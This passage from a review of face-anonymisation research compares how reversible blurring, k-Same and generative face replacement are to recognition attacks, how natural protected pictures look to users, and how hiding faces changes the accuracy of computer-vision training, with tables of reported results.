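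The scores in SEBA describe the worst case. The software chooses people by looking at their protected pictures and then tests recognition on those same pictures, so some of the chosen people may look distinctive only by luck. In the study by Hanisch and colleagues, recognition accuracy for three people protected with k-Same-Pixel was about 60% when they were chosen at random and about 90% when they were chosen deliberately. Such a test can show that a method leaves some people exposed, but it overstates how many.

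### What later attacks add

*Fantômas* probably understates how reversible obfuscation is. Revelio later identified 96% of heavily blurred faces, though only when its database included the person. The fifteen methods also included no face-swapping models or similar editing generators, and Rosberg and colleagues have since reversed most of the ones they attacked. As with inpainting, whether a face can be recovered depends on what the generator received.

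*On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation* (Lorenz, Ludwig and colleagues, 2025) tested *instance augmentation*, which uses a diffusion model to redraw people in a picture. To keep the new person in the old one's pose, the model receives an outline of the person, a map of edges and a map of depth, which records how far each point is from the camera. The method's developers had suggested using it for anonymisation and reported that ArcFace identified only 0.14% of the redrawn faces.

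Lorenz and colleagues redrew CelebA's photographs in this way. They trained a network to give similar embeddings to a redrawn picture and a different, clear photograph of the same person. Then they tested it on 3,421 people not in the training set.

The network identified 69.7% when the gallery held all the other clear pictures of each person, and about 24% when it held just one. Guessing would succeed 0.03% of the time. An attacker trained only on edge maps of clear photographs, with no redrawn pictures, still identified 4.9%.

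A smaller test with about 100 people traced the leak to the edges and depth, which carried the shape of the original face into the new one. Giving the diffusion model only the edges, or only the depth, lowered accuracy slightly. Giving it only the outline lowered accuracy to 3.2% with one clear picture per person, compared with about 1% for guessing. The background stayed the same in every version, so it cannot explain most of the leak.

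Stenger, Busse and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Evaluating the Impact of Face Anonymization Methods on Computer Vision Tasks*, that recognisers rarely matched the protected faces, but an attack that searched for the person still succeeded at a high rate whatever the method. Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher (2026) found in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* that covering the face protected best in their test, while DeepPrivacy2, DeepPrivacy's successor, left people 22 times as easy to find as by random retrieval. That would be about a 7% chance of finding someone among 300 people, but only 0.2% among 10,000.

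### Whether protected pictures look natural

Even if removal protects better, people may avoid it because it spoils the picture. Todt and colleagues surveyed social media users about this. They protected ten CelebA portraits with each of the fifteen methods and showed every participant all ten, each with a different method or none. After they excluded 55 people who failed attention checks, 450 remained.

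Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the picture was appealing, whether it showed a natural human being, and whether they would use the method on social media. Todt and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared naturalness with reversibility.

The average naturalness score was 0.57. Among the methods above it, only DeepPrivacy also had low reversibility, though the k-Same methods came close. Fawkes looked the most natural but was highly reversible. Eye bars, noise and blurs also scored above average, which Todt and colleagues think may be because people are used to seeing them. Some reversible methods looked unnatural too, so choosing a less reversible method did not necessarily make the picture look worse.

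A natural-looking picture is not always useful. Participants saw cropped portraits of celebrities, not of their own friends. Someone sharing a holiday photograph may want friends to recognise the people in it, but DeepPrivacy replaces them with strangers.

Participants were also reluctant to use any of the methods, although more than 60% said they worried about automatic face recognition on social media. Average willingness scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, including those for the unaltered portraits.

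### Training software on pictures with hidden faces

Many organisations hide faces so that they can release pictures for training software. Mahloujifar and colleagues measured how much this lowers the software's accuracy. They found the faces in several large collections, hid them in four ways, and trained models on the results:

- a network that names the main object in a picture, trained on ImageNet
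- MetaCLIP, a model that links pictures with captions, trained on 2.1 billion pairs and then tested on ImageNet without further training
- a network that outlines objects in everyday photographs
- a network that estimates pose by matching the pixels of a person to points on a model of the body.

The last two scores are *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the software misses objects or reports false ones.

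| Faces in the training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | MetaCLIP accuracy | Outlining objects | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75.85% | 64.83% | 35.2 | 63.5 |
| Blurred | 74.98% | 64.35% | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| One flat colour, the face's average | 75.36% | 64.83% | 34.6 | 61.2 |
| 4 × 4 mosaic with noise | 75.33% | 64.67% | 34.6 | 61.4 |
| Black box | 75.09% | 64.38% | 34.4 | 61.0 |

Hiding faces lowered scores by less than one percentage point on the two tasks that involve naming objects. Pose estimation scores fell more, by 1.8 to 2.5 points, probably because the task needs detail from the body itself.

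Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that blurring keeps the most accuracy and black boxes the least. The pose scores support this, but on ImageNet the blurred pictures gave the lowest accuracy. Differences this small may also be due to chance. Blurring the faces in MetaCLIP's training pictures appeared to raise its accuracy on traffic signs from 35.5% to 39.0%, and black boxes appeared to lower it to 32.9%. Traffic signs have no faces, so these gaps probably come largely from randomness in training.

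In the table, a black box scored at most 0.7 points below a blur, so for these tasks a publisher gains almost nothing by choosing the blur, which leaves more of the face in the file.

#### Training on generated faces

Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, compared blurs and grey boxes with faces generated by DeepPrivacy2. They trained each model three times and tested it on clear pictures. The tasks were outlining objects in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and locating body joints and facial points in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Both tasks were scored by average precision.

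| Training pictures | Street scenes | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36.7 | 65.2 |
| Faces blurred | 36.4 | 53.5 |
| Faces covered in grey | 36.7 | 52.0 |
| Faces generated | 36.6 | 60.6 |
| Bodies covered in grey | 31.2 | 2.0 |
| Bodies generated | 34.6 | 15.6 |

Hiding faces made no noticeable difference in street scenes, where most faces take up less than 1% of the picture. In everyday photographs, where people often face the camera, grey boxes lowered the software's score by 13.2 points. The software became worse at finding people as well as at locating their eyes and noses. Hukkelås and Lindseth think it had learnt to treat a blur or a box as the sign of a person, which fails when faces are not hidden.

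Generated faces avoided about two thirds of that loss. Part of the remaining loss probably arose because the generator did not receive the positions of the eyes and nose, so the new faces had them in different places from the training labels.

Supplying those positions might make the pictures more useful, but it would also pass on measurements of the real face, as the first DeepPrivacy did. Lorenz and colleagues found the same conflict with edges and depth, which keep the redrawn person in line with the original labels but also let a trained network identify the real person.

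Replacing whole bodies protects more, but performance drops much further. Generated bodies reduced the score on everyday photographs from 65.2 to 15.6. Even then, Hukkelås and Lindseth do not claim that the method guarantees privacy.

#### Training on clear pictures, storing protected ones

An organisation that can lawfully train on clear pictures may be able to avoid part of this loss. Chen and colleagues studied image search for a police system in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which must hide personal details in closed cases before storing them. They trained some search models on clear pictures and others on pictures with pixelated, blurred or covered regions, then compared how closely each model's results on protected pictures matched the original system's results on clear ones.

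The models trained on clear pictures came closest to the original system's results, but this comparison favours them because the original system was also trained on clear pictures. A model trained on protected pictures could return different results that are equally useful and still score worse.
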